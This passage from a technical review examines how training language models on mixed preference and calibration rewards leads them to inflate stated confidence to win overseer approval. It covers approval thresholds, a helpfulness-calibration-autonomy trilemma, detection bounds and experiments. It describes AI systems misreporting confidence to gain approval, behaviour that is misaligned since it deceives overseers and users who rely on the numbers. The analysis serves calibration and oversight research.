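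If the prize is worth more than 0.16 under the Brier score, some agents below the 60% break-even point will also claim 100%. With a prize of 0.25, for example, every agent with at least a 50% chance does so. Lovén and Tarkoma propose approving claims of 100% only some of the time, which in this example is 64%. That lowers the expected prize to 0.16 and restores the cut-off at 60%, but the overseer then refuses 36% of the good proposals.

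Raising the bar also works only for agents that inflate their confidence. An honest agent with a 75% chance of success would miss an 80% bar, even though the overseer would want to approve it. The inflated number also does harm when someone other than the overseer uses it. Lovén and Tarkoma's examples are triage scores read by clinicians, forecasts that are averaged together, and risk estimates used to set insurance premiums. A chatbot's stated confidence is usually used by people other than an overseer too, because each reader decides separately what to do with it.

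### The trilemma and its assumptions

Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, draw a more pessimistic conclusion from almost the same model. They prove that an agent can't be fully helpful, calibrated and autonomous at once. Helpfulness means always choosing the most rewarding action, and autonomy means the overseer approves every action. With a sharp approval threshold, any two of the three are possible. The agent can report honestly and accept some refusals, inflate its reports to get every action approved, or choose safer actions it can honestly rate above the threshold.

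The theorem rests on a few assumptions:

- The agent knows its exact chance of success on each task, and the overseer doesn't.
- On some tasks, the most rewarding action has a chance of success below the approval threshold.
- Calibration means reporting the exact chance on every single task.
- For the third combination to be possible, every such task must also have a safer action that clears the threshold.

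The impossibility follows almost directly from these assumptions. If the best action has a 60% chance of success and the threshold is 80%, an honest agent that proposes it won't receive approval. But the result depends on how calibration is defined. Suppose an agent has a 70% chance of success on half its tasks and 95% on the other half. If it reports 82.5% every time, its ECE is zero, and its best action passes the 80% threshold on every task. Lovén and colleagues acknowledge that the impossibility disappears if calibration only requires zero ECE, but point out that the overseer learns nothing from such reports about the task at hand.

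The two papers also differ on inflation. Inflation counts as a failure in the trilemma, whereas Lovén and Tarkoma show that an overseer who knows the prize can allow for it and make no wrong decisions.

Inflation can be hard to detect from outcomes alone. Lovén and colleagues show that the number of outcomes needed is inversely proportional to the square of the inflation. By their bound, about 600 outcomes are enough to detect an inflation of 10 points with a 5% risk of either kind of error, but an inflation of 1 point would take about 60,000.

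### Whether training follows the formula

RLHF only makes highly rewarded answers more likely, without any agent bargaining with an overseer. Lovén and colleagues accept this and use their agent as shorthand for where the reward is highest, whether or not the language model ever computes its chance of success.

They also show how inflation can arise without any calculation by the model. If its stated confidence varies symmetrically around the honest value, the Brier reward penalises equal errors in either direction equally, so it doesn't move the average. The approval reward is slightly larger for higher reports, so training raises the average. The proof requires a symmetric spread with a single peak and no upper limit. With skewed reports, they find cases where training leaves the average at the honest value or lowers it. Real models mostly state a few round numbers near the top of the scale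 and can't go above 100%, so the proof doesn't strictly apply to them.

The effect also depends on how approval varies with stated confidence. If the approval bonus starts at 80%, a model that says 60% and never tries 80% won't find it, and training may leave the model honest. But models without calibration training already tend to state high confidence, as Wang, Luo and colleagues found, so they would receive the bonus from the first training step.

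The penalty for moving away from the starting model also changes the result. Take the linear example again, with the penalty strength of 0.1 used earlier, and suppose the starting model's reports have a bell-shaped spread of 10 points around some average. Ignoring the ends of the scale, the ideal solution has an average report of

(10 × starting average + 2 × belief + 0.2)/12.

If the starting model is honest on average, the inflation is only 1.7 points instead of 10. If the starting model says 80% when its belief should be 50%, it still says 77% after training. The penalty keeps stated confidence close to where it started, whether or not it was honest, and in this example the starting model matters much more than the approval.

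### Measuring the approval, or removing it

A developer chooses the weight of the accuracy score, but the value of approval is implicit in the reward model. The developer can measure it by giving the reward model the same answer with different levels of stated confidence and comparing the scores. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* made a similar comparison, but counted which version scored higher. The formula requires the size of the difference at every confidence level, and that may vary with the question and the wording.

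Boutilier's analysis indicates how accurate the measurement would have to be if we treat each level of stated confidence as a decision with its own bonus. If the developer knows every bonus to within a range of width δ and subtracts the midpoint, the model's best report differs from its belief by at most √(δ/β). With β = 1, a range of 0.01 allows an error of up to 10 percentage points. Halving this maximum error requires a range a quarter as wide.

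An overseer who relies on a raised bar has the same problem. If the prize in the earlier example is really 0.09 rather than 0.04, agents whose belief is 50% or higher will clear the 80% bar.

Increasing β makes approval matter less. At β = 10, a linear bonus with γ = 0.2 inflates reports by only 1 point. But Tan and colleagues proved that a model can earn more reward by answering wrongly on purpose if the Brier term outweighs the reward for correctness, so the developer would have to increase that reward too. The preference reward would then have a tenth of its previous weight relative to the other two, so it would also do less to encourage clarity, relevance and everything else the developer added it for.

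A simpler method would be to remove the stated confidence before the reward model rates the answer, and to score the confidence separately against the known outcome. The preference reward then can't depend on the stated confidence, so there is no such effect to estimate or subtract. PPO-C already removes the confidence, but then rewards it with an improper score based on the reward model's rating of the answer. Lovén and colleagues suggest a related design in which one part of the system chooses the action and a separate critic, trained only on accuracy, states the confidence.

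Neither approach covers the tone of the answer. A model could still gain approval by writing "clearly" and "without doubt" in an answer while honestly stating 60% confidence in it, and readers might focus more on the wording than on the number.

### Experiments with mixed rewards

Lovén and colleagues tested their model by selecting answers rather than by training a language model. They gave Qwen2.5-7B 100 tasks in arithmetic, factual knowledge and programming, and sampled up to 32 answers to each. For each task, a program then picked the answer with the highest sum of Brier reward and a bonus for confidence above a threshold.

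With no prize, picking the best of 32 answers roughly halved the Brier score compared with taking a single answer. With a prize of 4, the Brier score was 41% worse than with no prize. With a prize and a threshold of 70%, 66% of the answers picked on tasks the model usually failed had a confidence between 70% and 80%, compared with 19% without selection. Two other models showed the same pattern.

These results mostly confirm the arithmetic. The Brier penalty cannot exceed 1, so with a prize of 4 the program always selects an answer above the threshold over one below it. The confidence also came from the average probability of the answer's tokens. The researchers first tried stated confidence, but it was 100% for 93% of the selected answers and 95% for the rest, which left almost no variation to select on. They leave open whether training would produce the same inflated confidence.

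Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, did train a model on a mixed reward. Qwen2.5-7B worked through household tasks in a text-based game called ALFWorld, and at every step it stated its confidence that it would eventually succeed. One version of the reward combined the Brier score with a small bonus for the confidence itself,

0.1 × 4c(1 − c),

which is highest at 50% and zero at both ends. Hathidara added it to keep the model from settling on 0% or 100%.

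This bonus distorts the best report towards the middle. Adding it to the Brier reward and setting the slope to zero gives

c = (p + 0.2)/1.4.

A model with a 90% chance of success should therefore report 79%, and one that is certain to succeed should report 86%. A reader who knew the formula could recover the model's belief from its report, since each belief still leads to a different report.

Training cut the ECE from 0.42 to below 0.12, so a mixed reward can greatly improve calibration even though the report that maximizes it isn't honest. But every calibration reward in the live game included this kind of bonus or a related one, so the experiment can't show how much distortion the bonus caused. Hathidara also compared several scoring rules on recorded attempts at an online shopping task. Six kinds of reward, including the improper absolute gap, gave similar AUROCs, between 0.82 and 0.88.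 But AUROC wouldn't change if a model added 10 points to every report.

None of these experiments adds a proper score to a reward learned from human preferences. Sahoo proposes adding a penalty to the RLHF reward, but that penalty is the absolute gap, which is not a proper score. If a developer applied it to stated confidence with a weight of 1, the model would do best to claim 100% whenever its belief exceeded 50%. A linear approval of γ = 0.2 would lower that threshold to 40%.

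A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same preference and Brier rewards, but include the stated confidence in the reward model's input for only one of them. If the formula describes training well, that copy should become more confident by about γ/(2β), minus any reduction caused by the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

Developers can also apply the two rewards one after the other. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* takes models that have finished preference training and fine-tunes them on multiple-choice questions with known answers. This stage uses the log score and does not reward approval. It lowered expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.14–0.20 to 0.02–0.07, largely without hurting performance. When the researchers pushed for higher accuracy, however, calibration suffered, and they had to add a separate penalty for calibration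 error. They worked with token probabilities, so it is still unknown whether the same sequence would repair stated confidence. A later round of preference training could also inflate the models' confidence again.
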